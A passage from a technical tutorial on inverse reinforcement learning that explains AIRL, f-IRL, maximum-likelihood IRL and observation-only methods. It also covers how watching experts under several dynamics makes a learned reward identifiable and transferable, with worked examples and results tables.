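| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 |
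| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 |
| AIRL, action-dependent reward | −31.2 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | −29.9 |
| Whole-trajectory method, state-only reward | −41.8 |
| Whole-trajectory method, action-dependent reward | −40.2 |

AIRL's state-only reward has a transfer error of 0.37, compared with about 22.8 for its action-dependent reward. The action-dependent reward did no better than the unretrained GAIL policy, as expected if it mostly rewarded the agent for copying the expert's old route. Restricting the reward to state is not enough by itself. The whole-trajectory method (bottom two rows) failed with either kind of reward, and Fu and colleagues report that it did badly even at learning rewards for the original task.

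On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine plot the state-only reward across the maze and point out that it contains little shaping, so it works wherever the wall is. The theorem only partly explains this success. It assumes that f is optimal in every state, but the expert always went round on the left, so its demonstrations contain little direct information about the right-hand side. The reward there depended on which states the learner's own policies visited during training and on how g extrapolated, and a simple g probably helped.

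Other researchers have had mixed results with the same maze. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found a large advantage for the state-only version of AIRL, which scored −8.07 after the wall moved, compared with −19.28 for the action-dependent version. But a policy trained on the true reward scored −4.98, so the state-only reward left a larger transfer error than in the original experiment. Gleave and colleagues had much less success: their state-only AIRL reward produced a score of −22.7 in the changed maze, against −6.59 for the true reward. The action-dependent version was again worse, at −29.0. All three experiments therefore favour the state-only reward, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to use. (On the disabled ant, the state-only reward again beat the action-dependent one but fell well short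 of the true reward.)

Restricting the reward to state can also hurt performance when the environment doesn't change. Fu and colleagues tested how well the two versions of AIRL imitated demonstrations on four standard tasks, with 50 demonstrations each and no change in the environment. The state-only version scored slightly worse on a pendulum and a simulated swimmer, and somewhat worse on the ant (1,089 versus 1,239). On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, it scored 892, less than half the action-dependent version's 1,840. Qureshi and colleagues note that the true reward in locomotion tasks includes a penalty for large actions, which a function of state leaves out.

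### AIRL still needs the expert's actions

AIRL's final reward takes only a state as input, but the algorithm cannot learn it from demonstrations that record only states. In the second step of the training loop, AIRL evaluates the discriminator on the expert's transitions. The discriminator contains π(a|s), the probability that the learner's current policy would take the expert's action a in state s, and AIRL cannot compute this probability without recorded actions.

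The requirement is explicit in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the implementation in the open-source Python library imitation. The code calculates the discriminator's log-odds as the learned reward minus log π(a|s) for both expert and learner data, and raises an error if log π(a|s) is missing. When the user requests a reward to use after training, the code returns g without the shaping term.

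Because π is the learner's policy, the expert's actions must also be ones the learner could take, which rules out actions recorded from an expert with a different kind of body.

A learner also cannot simply delete π(a|s) from the discriminator. That term makes f converge to the expert's advantage, and the proof that g recovers the true reward starts from that result. An algorithm that is given only states therefore needs a different objective. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state, instead of comparing their actions.

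## Learning a state reward without seeing actions

f-IRL, the method of Ni and colleagues, adjusts a reward r(s) until its soft-optimal policy has the same state marginal as the expert. The state marginal, written ρ_E(s) for the expert and ρ(s) for the agent, is the share of time steps spent in each state, whatever their order.

### How the reward changes

f-IRL measures the gap between the distributions with an f-divergence,

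D = Σ ρ(s) f(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)), summing over states,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the distributions are the same, D is zero. To reduce D, the learner has to know how a change in the reward would alter the agent's visits. Ni and colleagues start from a formula for the probability that a soft-optimal agent follows a whole trajectory τ of T steps:

P(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp(Σ r(s_t)/λ),

where p(τ) multiplies the transition probabilities along the way. Raising the reward of one state makes every trajectory through it more likely, and so also increases visits to the other states on those trajectories. If N(s) counts the visits to s in an episode, a small increase in the reward of s* changes ρ(s) at the rate cov(N(s), N(s*))/(λT). Combining this with the derivative of D gives the main theorem:

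∇D = (1/λT) cov(Σ h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ(s_t)), Σ ∇r(s_t)).

Both sums run over the states of one trajectory, and the covariance is over the agent's own trajectories. ∇ means the derivative with respect to the reward's parameters, and h(u) = f(u) − u f'(u). Ni and colleagues use three divergences:

| Divergence | h(u), up to a constant | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) | −u | expert states that the agent neglects |
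| Reverse KL | −log u | agent visits to states that the expert avoids |
| Jensen–Shannon | −log(1 + u) | both, within a fixed limit |

In each case, h falls as u rises. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of states that are common in episodes where the agent reached many places it visits too rarely, and lowers the reward of states that are common in the other episodes. For example, a doorway can gain reward because the expert spends its time in the room behind it.

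For example, suppose an episode lasts one step, in which the agent moves to L or R. The expert goes to R 80% of the time. The learned reward starts at zero, so with λ = 1 the agent goes each way half the time, and the ratio ρ_E/ρ is 1.6 at R and 0.4 at L. The derivative of the forward KL divergence is −0.3 with respect to r(R) and 0.3 with respect to r(L), so the update raises r(R) and lowers r(L). The updates stop when the agent also goes to R 80% of the time, which happens when r(R) exceeds r(L) by log 4, or about 1.39.

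By then the ratio is 1 everywhere. The ratio only determines how the reward is updated, so the reward keeps its learned values instead of becoming constant across states as GAIL's does. A new policy trained from scratch on a reward difference of 1.39 would again go to R 80% of the time. Ni and colleagues call such a reward stationary.

The trajectory formula is exact only when transitions are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state. Suppose an agent has a single action, which leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. With λ = 1, the formula gives the better state a probability of 73%, although the true probability is 50%. This error is probably small in the experiments of Ni and colleagues, because the simulated physics is deterministic and the robots start each episode in nearly the same posture.

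### Training on samples

With a recording of an expert, the learner has samples of states and not the distribution ρ_E itself. f-IRL estimates the ratio ρ_E/ρ with a classifier D(s), which works like GAIL's discriminator but takes only states as input. For the best possible classifier, D/(1 − D) equals the ratio. The training loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward with soft reinforcement learning, and record its trajectories.
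2. Train the classifier to tell the expert's states from the policy's.
3. Calculate the covariance over the recorded trajectories, with D/(1 − D) as the ratio.
4. Move the reward's parameters a small step against the gradient, then return to step 1.

In principle, step 1 should run until the policy is optimal, but in the locomotion experiments, Ni and colleagues trained the previous round's policy for only ten more episodes before each reward update.

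Ni and colleagues also changed the gradient by calculating the covariance over an equal mixture of the agent's trajectories and the expert's. They did this because an untrained robot that falls over at once never produces an episode much like the expert's, so the covariance over its own episodes contains almost no information. The mixture biases the gradient, but the bias disappears once the two sets of trajectories have the same distribution.

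The effect of the mixture is easy to work out. The covariance over two equal groups is the average of the covariances within them plus a term for the difference between them:

¼ × (difference in average Σ h) × (difference in average Σ ∇r(s_t)).

While the agent's own episodes are uninformative, this last term accounts for most of the reward update. It raises the reward of states common in the expert's trajectories and lowers the reward of states common in the agent's. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same update, so in practice f-IRL starts out close to that older method.

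f-IRL can also do without demonstrations if an engineer writes down the desired distribution of states. Ni and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm, asking for fingertip positions spread around one goal or split between two. The reverse KL version is convenient here because the engineer's numbers do not have to add up to 1. Rescaling them only adds a constant to h, and the covariance ignores constants.

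### Imitation from one trajectory

Ni and colleagues then gave each method a single expert trajectory for each of four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and an ant. The table shows the trained policy's return as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
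| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| f-IRL, Jensen–Shannon | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-MAX (adversarial imitation) | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Behaviour cloning failed even with the expert's actions, so on these tasks a learner gains more from practising in the environment than from knowing the actions in one short recording. One recording is still very useful here because it contains the same running stride many times.

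f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL are almost level on three of the four robots. On the ant, the forward KL version did much better, but maximum-entropy IRL varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2,721 around an average return of 3,179. With 16 trajectories it reached 0.81, against 0.84 for forward KL. The advantage of f-IRL is thus mainly one of reliability with very little data.

The AIRL row is weak evidence against AIRL because Ni and colleagues tested their own version, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original. They could not get it to work on most tasks, even after a great deal of tuning, although the original had done fairly well at imitation on an ant task. Still, the failure suggests that AIRL is hard to tune.

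### The likelihood of unrecorded actions

The maximum-entropy update also has a direct justification in terms of likelihood. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, look for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable, assuming a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1. If π_r is the soft-optimal policy for a reward r, they maximise the average over expert trajectories of

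Σ γᵗ log π_r(a_t|s_t).

This expression contains the expert's actions, so it seems useless for a recording that lacks them. But log π_r is Q − V, and writing out Q gives r(s_t,a_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) for each step, on average. The values then cancel along the trajectory, as the bonuses do in potential shaping, leaving

average of Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t) − average of V(s₀).

The value V(s₀) depends on the reward and the environment but not on the expert's actions. Actions remain only as an input to the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, r(s), actions no longer appear, so the learner can compare rewards by how probable they make the expert's actions without knowing those actions.

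The gradient is the expert's average of Σ γᵗ∇r(s_t) minus the same average for π_r, and both averages can be computed from visited states alone. In the example with L and R, this gives an increase of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the reward at R, the same as in f-IRL. The cancellation holds only if the expert acted under the learner's transition law, since otherwise the values in Q would not match the states that followed.

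Lemma 3 of the paper restates the problem for state-only rewards. It proves that maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising

average of V(s₀) under π_r − average of V(s₀) under the expert's policy,

where both values use the learned reward and include entropy bonuses. The gap is never negative, because π_r is optimal for that reward, and it is zero only if the expert's policy is optimal for it too. A learner without action data cannot calculate the expert's entropy bonus. Fortunately, the bonus is the same for every candidate reward, so it doesn't affect which one minimises the gap.

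Zeng and colleagues also avoid the compute-heavy inner loop of earlier algorithms, by alternating between one policy improvement and one small reward update. They prove that the average squared gradient of the likelihood shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds. For rewards that are linear in their parameters, including a table with one number per state, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, so the algorithm approaches the best fit, whereas f-IRL has no comparable guarantee.

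They tested both kinds of reward on five simulated robots, again with one expert trajectory. The percentages below are their reported average returns divided by the expert's.

| Robot | Maximum likelihood, r(s) | Maximum likelihood, r(s,a) | f-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Half-cheetah | 88% | 80% | 86% |
| Walker | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| Ant | 79% | 84% | 77% |
| Humanoid | 101% | 98% | 98% |

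Restricting the reward to state reduced performance only slightly here and improved it on two robots. By contrast, Fu and colleagues' state-only version lost half its score on the half-cheetah. At least part of that loss therefore probably came from AIRL's training rather than the restriction itself. Maximum likelihood and f-IRL performed too similarly to show that either imitates better.

### What missing actions cost

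These experiments do not settle how much information about the expert disappears with the actions. Suppose an observer knows the transition law and the exact frequency of each move from s to s':

p(s'|s) = Σ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a), summing over actions.

In each state, this is a set of linear equations for the unknown probabilities π(a|s). When the expert gives every action a positive probability, the equations have only one solution if and only if the distributions T(·|s,a) are linearly independent, meaning that no action's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. On a grid where four moves lead to four different squares, the distributions are independent, and the observer can infer each action from the next state.

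Now suppose action x always leads to state A, y always leads to B, and z leads to each with probability 0.5, so z's next-state distribution is the average of the other two. If the expert reaches A half the time, it may be choosing z almost always, splitting its choices almost evenly between x and y, or doing anything in between. A general reward r(s,a) allows all of these, because the expert might like or dislike z regardless of where it leads. Not seeing the actions then adds an ambiguity to those that exist even when the observer knows the full policy. The same happens whenever a state has more actions than possible next states.

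A state-only reward removes this extra ambiguity. In the soft-optimal policy, r(s) is the same for every action in s and cancels, leaving

π(a|s) ∝ exp((γ/λ) Σ T(s'|s,a)V(s')).

Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. The vector T(·|s,a) describes each action, the numbers γV(s')/λ are the unknown parameters, and the observed p(·|s) is the average of the vectors under the policy. Two different members of an exponential family never have the same average, so p(·|s) determines the policy.

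To prove this, suppose two such policies π₁ and π₂ produce the same p(·|s). The difference log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of T(·|s,a), so its average over actions depends only on the average of those vectors. That average is p(·|s) under both policies, so the difference has the same average under π₁ as under π₂. Averaged over π₁, the difference is KL(π₁‖π₂), which cannot be negative. Averaged over π₂, it is −KL(π₂‖π₁), which cannot be positive. Since the two averages are equal, both are zero, and the policies are identical.

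In the example, an expert who reaches A half the time must value A and B equally and so choose x, y and z with probability 1/3 each. If the expert reaches A 75% of the time, the only soft-optimal solution is 62% for x, 27% for z and 12% for y, after rounding. If two actions have exactly the same effects, the expert must use them equally often. Given the transition law and λ, missing actions therefore add no ambiguity about a state-only reward beyond what remains when the observer knows the full policy. (Without λ, the observer could still find the policy but not the scale of the reward.)

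This result concerns perfect data on successive states. f-IRL uses only the state marginal, which does not record which state followed which, but this is also enough under the same assumptions. Suppose two state-only rewards r₁ and r₂ have soft-optimal policies π₁ and π₂ with the same state marginal. Any state-only reward gives the same total for both policies, because their marginals match. Since π₁ maximises reward plus entropy bonus under r₁, its bonus must be at least as large as that of π₂. The same argument under r₂ shows that the bonus of π₂ is at least as large as that of π₁. The bonuses are therefore equal, so both policies are soft-optimal under r₁, and they must be the same policy because the soft-optimal policy is unique.

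This fills a gap in the case for f-IRL. Ni and colleagues argue that f-IRL recovers the true reward up to a constant, relying on Fu and colleagues' theorem about decomposable dynamics. That theorem assumes a reward that reproduces the expert's policy, whereas f-IRL only matches the expert's state marginal. By the argument above, a reward that matches the marginal also reproduces the policy if the expert is soft-optimal for some r(s), with the learner's λ, dynamics and starting states. Ni and colleagues used the same λ of 0.2 for expert and learner in their locomotion tests, but a human demonstrator's λ is unknown.

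If the assumption about the expert fails, f-IRL can learn the wrong behavior. For example, suppose a runner circles a track clockwise from a random starting point, and the recorded state is position alone. The runner spends equal time everywhere on the track, as would someone wandering back and forth at random. f-IRL would match this state marginal with a constant reward, which produces random wandering. Adding velocity to the state fixes this because clockwise and anticlockwise motion then count as different states.

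Not seeing actions can greatly increase the amount of data needed, even when it causes no ambiguity in principle. Suppose action x leads to state A with probability 0.51 and action y leads there with probability 0.49. An observer who sees the actions needs about 25 visits to the state to estimate how often the expert chooses x to within 10 percentage points (one standard error). An observer who sees only the next states must estimate the frequency of A to within 0.2 points, which takes about 62,500 visits.

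The observer must also use the transition dynamics that the expert faced, which may differ from the learner's. In 2020, Gangwani and Peng designed I2L, a method for imitation when the two differ.

### Recent methods

Much recent work on state-only data, which Burnwal and colleagues survey under the name "learning from observation", aims to produce a policy. Many of these methods compute a reward during training, but this reward, like GAIL's, often becomes less informative as the agent comes to match the expert.

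Successor feature matching is a clear case. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, describe each state by a list of learned features φ(s) and estimate the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects. If ψ_E and ψ_π are the totals for the expert and the agent, the agent's reward is proportional to

φ(s) · (ψ_E − ψ_π).

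At any moment this reward depends only on the state, but its weights change as the agent learns and reach zero when the totals match. The method avoids adversarial training but produces only a policy. Given one demonstration without actions, its average normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors' across ten simulated control tasks.

The same is true of SMILING, the method in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen et al., 2024). It adapts diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. One network learns to predict the noise added to the expert's states, and another learns to predict the noise added to states from the learner's earlier policies. SMILING penalizes the agent in states where the expert's network predicts the noise less accurately than the learner's. The expert's network stays fixed, but SMILING refits the learner's in every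 round. If the two state distributions match, the networks make the same predictions and the penalty is zero. Given five state-only expert episodes, SMILING matched the expert on five of six tasks, including several with a simulated humanoid.

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained a system called MPAIL2 on physical robots from camera images, with no recorded actions and no pre-training. It learns a compressed description of each image, a model of how actions change that description, and a reward for moving from one description to the next. The robot uses all three to plan. It learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes. Its best saved checkpoint succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 12% for behaviour cloning, which was given the recorded actions.

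MPAIL2's reward does not have to vanish when the robot succeeds, because training compares the expert with all the robot's past attempts, including failures. To test transfer, Han and colleagues changed the direction in which the robot had to place the object, supplied new demonstrations and continued training every network, including the reward, from its earlier weights. Success at the best checkpoint was 94%, against 53% for a robot trained from scratch, but at the final checkpoint the figures were 47% and 43%. Any benefit could have come from the image description or the model of the robot's movements rather than from the reward.

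*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from expert videos that engineers can reuse. It trains a network to predict the time between two frames of a video as a fraction of the video's length, with a minus sign if the frames are in reverse order. It then freezes the network and rewards the robot at each step with the predicted time between its last two camera images, which is positive when the robot makes progress and negative when it loses progress. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 videos per task, new policies trained this way succeeded almost every time on nine.

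Those policies also received a separate signal when they completed the task. The learned part of the reward resembles potential shaping, with the negative of the estimated time remaining as the potential. If the network's predictions were perfectly consistent, the undiscounted rewards along a path would add up to the progress between its first and last frames, so a detour would not reduce the total. That would be useful if a moved wall forced a detour. But the network learns from videos made under one set of dynamics, and its predictions may be wrong for frames that the expert never passed through. Liu and colleagues added human videos to a single robot video on three tasks, so the demonstrator's body could differ from the robot's, but they did not change the robot's dynamics between learning the reward and training a policy on it.

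## Second view: watch the expert under several dynamics

A state-only reward cannot in general penalize effort or fuel use. An observer who sees the expert under several dynamics can instead let the reward depend on actions and use the varied data to rule out wrong rewards.

In the swapped-actions example, the misleading reward matched the expert's behavior only before the swap. Afterwards the expert takes y, while an agent with that reward would still take x, so watching the expert in both environments rules the reward out.

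More data from a single environment would not have done so, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms. The choice of environment matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where teaching in environment 1 produces a reward that works in both, while teaching only in environment 2 leaves rewards that can fail in environment 1.

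### Letting the learner design the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that chooses the environments in which it observes the expert. The expert maximises reward with no entropy bonus, and its reward depends only on the state. Amin and Singh separate ambiguity that further experiments can remove from ambiguity about the reward's units. No experiment can remove the second kind, because multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant to every reward never changes what this expert does.

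Their example of the removable kind is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that is sometimes on the way. An experimenter can compare the two rewards by moving the walls to find out how far away x must be before the agent settles for y.

If the learner can choose any transition law at all, it can find the whole reward in three steps:

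1. Find the best state. Put the states in pairs, and in each state let one action stay there and another move to its partner. The agent's choice shows which state of the pair it prefers, so each environment halves the number of candidates.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state s, let the agent either stay forever or take a gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent stays, r(s) is at least as high as the gamble's average reward. Adjust α by binary search until the agent is indifferent.

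Each environment tests many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the reward range, about 20 environments are enough to determine the reward up to scale and shift.

Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the inferred rewards were wrong by more than 5 on at least one square, even for the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. The largest error fell to 0.97 after 25 random mazes, and to 0.27 after 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible.

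### Adding known rewards

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gave the learner another way to experiment. A human faces a series of tasks, each with a known reward R(s), and acts to maximise R(s) + θ(s), where θ is unknown but the same in every task. For a driver, R might reward parking the car and θ might represent courtesy to other road users. Since R has known units, it fixes the scale of θ, and only an added constant remains undetermined.

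The dynamics can stay fixed. In the simplest design, the human can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. If the human stays when R(s) = −0.3 and leaves when R(s) = −0.4, then θ(s) is between 0.3 and 0.4. A binary search over R finds θ in every state at once, and the number of demonstrations grows as log(1/ε). The learner needs to know only how often the human visits each state, not the actions.

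In a harder version, the learner cannot choose the tasks, and an adversary may pick both the dynamics and R. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the human gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than ε compared with the best one. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every reward still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner then fits a smaller one around what is left. Amin and colleagues proved that this learner makes at most order d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε).

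This guarantee is weak for large problems. On a 100-square grid with ε = 0.1, the explicit bound in their proof is about 119,000 mistakes. But the bound holds even if the learner never identifies θ. If the adversary repeats one task forever, the learner finds out little about θ but can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes.

### Two experts with the same reward

Cao and colleagues showed that two environments are usually enough, and that nobody has to design them. Their theorem covers rewards of the form r(s,a) and soft-optimal experts. Suppose two experts have the same reward but different transition laws T₁ and T₂, different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, or both. As shown earlier, each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains that expert's unknown value function. Setting the two formulas equal gives

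[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a)v₁(s')] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a)v₂(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

The observer knows everything except v₁ and v₂, and each pair of state and action gives one linear equation. On the 100-square grid with four moves, this makes 400 equations in 200 unknowns.

The equations can determine the reward only up to a constant at best, because adding c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) but changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the only solutions are constant functions when the right-hand side is zero. Their Theorem 2 states that for such a pair, either no reward fits both experts or the reward that does is unique up to a constant.

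If no reward fits, an observer with exact policies can tell that some assumption is wrong, whether about the shared reward, the dynamics or λ. For example, when there are many more equations than unknowns, two experts with different goals will usually produce contradictory equations.

Unlike Amin and Singh's learner, an observer who knows λ also recovers the scale of the reward, because the experts are soft-optimal.

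Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted a reward to one expert with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted reward reproduced the expert's policy almost exactly but was far from the true reward. When they added a second expert in the same environment with a discount factor of 0.25, the fitted reward matched the true one up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

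### A rank test for identifiability

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is hard to check directly, because it refers to all possible functions v₁ and v₂. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix with one row for each state and action and 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

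rank = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of independent equations. It can be at most one less than the number of unknowns, because the equations never determine the added constant. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so an engineer can run the test before collecting any demonstrations.

For example, consider a lamp that is either on or off, and an agent that can wait or press a button. In environment 1, pressing switches the lamp to its other state and waiting leaves it alone. In environment 2, the lamp switches at every step unless the agent presses the button. Both discount factors are 0.9. In environment 1, waiting while the lamp is on leaves it on, so v₁(on) has the coefficient 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The full matrix is:

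| State and action | v₁(on) | v₁(off) | v₂(on) | v₂(off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, wait | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| off, wait | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| on, press | 1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| off, press | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The rank is four, the number of unknowns, minus the number that remain free when each row's total is set to zero. Let D₁ = v₁(on) − v₁(off) and D₂ = v₂(on) − v₂(off). Subtracting the second row from the first gives 0.1D₁ = 1.9D₂, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives 1.9D₁ = 0.1D₂. Both equations hold only if D₁ and D₂ are zero, so v₁ and v₂ are constant. By the first row, the two constants are equal. One unknown remains free, so the rank is 3, which is 2|S| − 1. Two experts are enough to identify any reward r(s,a) here, including one that penalizes pressing the button.

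If both environments had the wiring of environment 1, the same subtractions would give D₁ = D₂ twice. Two numbers would remain free, so the rank would be 2 and the test would fail.

A small error in an estimated transition probability can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a version for estimated matrices. It requires the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another independent equation, to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. Here ε limits the error in each action's transition matrix. For the lamp, the singular value is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.8ε, so the conclusion holds if ε is below 0.11. This is the case when every estimated probability is within 5 percentage points of the truth.

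Rolland and colleagues proved that experts who differ only in their discount factors also pass the test exactly when one expert would be enough to identify a state-only reward. Varying the discount factor therefore works in the same environments as the state-only approach, but it also works for rewards that depend on actions.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

No number of experts will identify the reward if some part of the state changes independently of everything else. Suppose a timer controls the lamp and neither action affects it. In environment 1 the timer switches the lamp on 10% of steps, and in environment 2 on 30%. Pressing then has the same effect as waiting, so the last two rows of the matrix repeat the first two and the rank is only 2.

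The missing information is how much the expert values light. A bonus of 10 for every step with the lamp on would add the same amount to every policy's total reward, since no policy can change how long the lamp is on. The bonus would therefore not affect what the expert does under any timer setting.

Rolland and colleagues prove this for any exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its current value. An observer can add a separate constant to the reward for each value of the variable without changing any expert's behaviour. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state does not help, because these constants are a function of the state. Exogenous variables, such as the weather, customer demand and stock prices, are common in practice.

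### Transfer without knowing the whole reward

An unidentified bonus for light does no harm as long as a timer controls the lamp. Rolland and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement than identifying the reward. They say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits the experts in environments 1 and 2 produces an optimal policy in environment 3.

Their test imagines a third expert. It adds |S| columns to the matrix for the third expert's values, and rows that set the third expert's formula for the reward equal to the first expert's. Transfer is guaranteed if and only if

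rank with three environments = rank with two environments + |S|.

When this holds, adding the third expert doesn't change the number of free values. Watching that expert would rule out no more rewards, so all the remaining ones already agree with its behaviour.

For the lamp on a timer, two environments leave 4 − 2 = 2 numbers free. If environment 3 has another timer, the larger matrix has 6 columns and rank 4, which also leaves 2, so the condition holds and an engineer can use any reward that fits. If environment 3 instead has a working button, the rank is 5 and one number is free, so the condition fails. A third expert would have revealed how much it values light. Without knowing this, the engineer may train an agent that keeps the lamp on for no reason.

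The same test applies to a change in the discount factor. A reward learned from two experts in the same environment with different discount factors generalises to any third discount factor if one action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions. An action that leaves the state unchanged always meets this condition. If no action meets it, transfer can fail, and Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions.

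### Experiments with known policies

Rolland and colleagues first applied the rank test to 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 2 × 18 − 1 = 35 every time, so the reward was identifiable in all of them. This suggests that failures come from special structure, such as an exogenous variable, rather than chance.

Real environments differ from each other less than random ones do, so the grid experiment is more informative. The agent moved around 100 squares and, with probability α, went to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. The true reward included a different penalty for each direction, from 0 (up) to 30 (right), which no state-only reward could represent. Two experts with α = 0.2 and α = 0.4 were enough to recover this reward up to a constant, as were two experts with the same α but different discount factors.

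The researchers then added wind, which pushed the agent one extra step in a random direction. The state included the current wind direction, making 400 states. Because the wind direction was exogenous, the reward was no longer identifiable. Each expert faced a different distribution of winds. With four experts, the test for transfer to a new wind distribution succeeded, and a policy trained on the recovered reward matched one trained on the true reward. Adding further experts revealed nothing more. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is related to the number of wind directions, which was also four.

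Their last example was a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. Its state combined 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of exogenous productivity. Two versions of the model, with random productivity shocks of typical size 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for identification, which leaves 248 numbers free instead of one. Yet the pair passed the test for transfer to a third version with shocks of size 0.6, and the recovered reward again produced the right policy.

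Rolland and colleagues could also identify this firm's reward exactly by combining the varied data with the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, with unknown weights. The matrix then had 803 columns and rank 803, so not even a constant was left undetermined.

In all these experiments, the observer had the exact policies and transition probabilities. The results confirm the algebra and show that a reward can transfer even when much of it is unknown, but they do not test learning from a limited set of recordings.

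### What the observer must already know

The observer must know each expert's dynamics and discount factor, and the experts must share a reward, though two people in different environments may want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert adapt as its environment changes, which they consider natural in finance, where conditions change constantly. This makes it more plausible that the reward stays the same, but the expert has to adapt fully to each change before its behaviour fits the equations.

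The experts must also be soft-optimal or something close to it. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to experts who maximise reward plus certain other bonuses for varied behaviour. The results do not cover an expert who always takes the best action, because that expert's policy does not show how much worse the other actions are. Amin and Singh's method works with such experts but needs carefully designed environments.

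The theorems of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues assume that the experts' policies, and so their actions, are known. Every equation has log π(a|s) on its right-hand side, and an observer who records only states cannot estimate this term by counting actions. The observer can still work out the policies from the observed transitions if the actions in each state have linearly independent effects. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state would also make this possible, but the observer collected varied data to avoid that assumption.

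Amin and colleagues' method does not need the actions, but it too assumes that the reward depends on the state alone.

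## Third view: handle the change in dynamics without identifying the true reward

An engineer whose robot has lost two legs needs a good two-legged gait, even if the reward that produces it isn't the expert's true reward. A reward can pass Rolland and colleagues' test for transfer while much of the true reward remains unknown, but the test requires exact transition probabilities and several experts. Other researchers have tried to get good behaviour in the new environment without working out which rewards are consistent with the data.

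An incorrect learned reward can still produce optimal behavior under some changes in dynamics, but not all. Suppose a building has three exits, worth 10, 9 and 0, and a learner has inferred values of 10, 2 and 0. No rescaling or added constant turns one list into the other. But both lists rank the exits in the same order, so an agent trained on the inferred values will take the best exit it can reach, whichever exits are locked, as long as its actions have deterministic effects. Now suppose it must choose between the middle exit and a corridor that leads to either of the other two with equal probability. The corridor is worth 5 on average under both lists. The agent should take the middle exit, which is worth 9, but it takes the corridor because it values the middle exit at only 2.

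Some methods of this kind learn a reward from a compressed description of the situation that is meant to leave out the dynamics. Others train the learner directly in the new environment and correct for the difference between its dynamics and those of the expert's environment.

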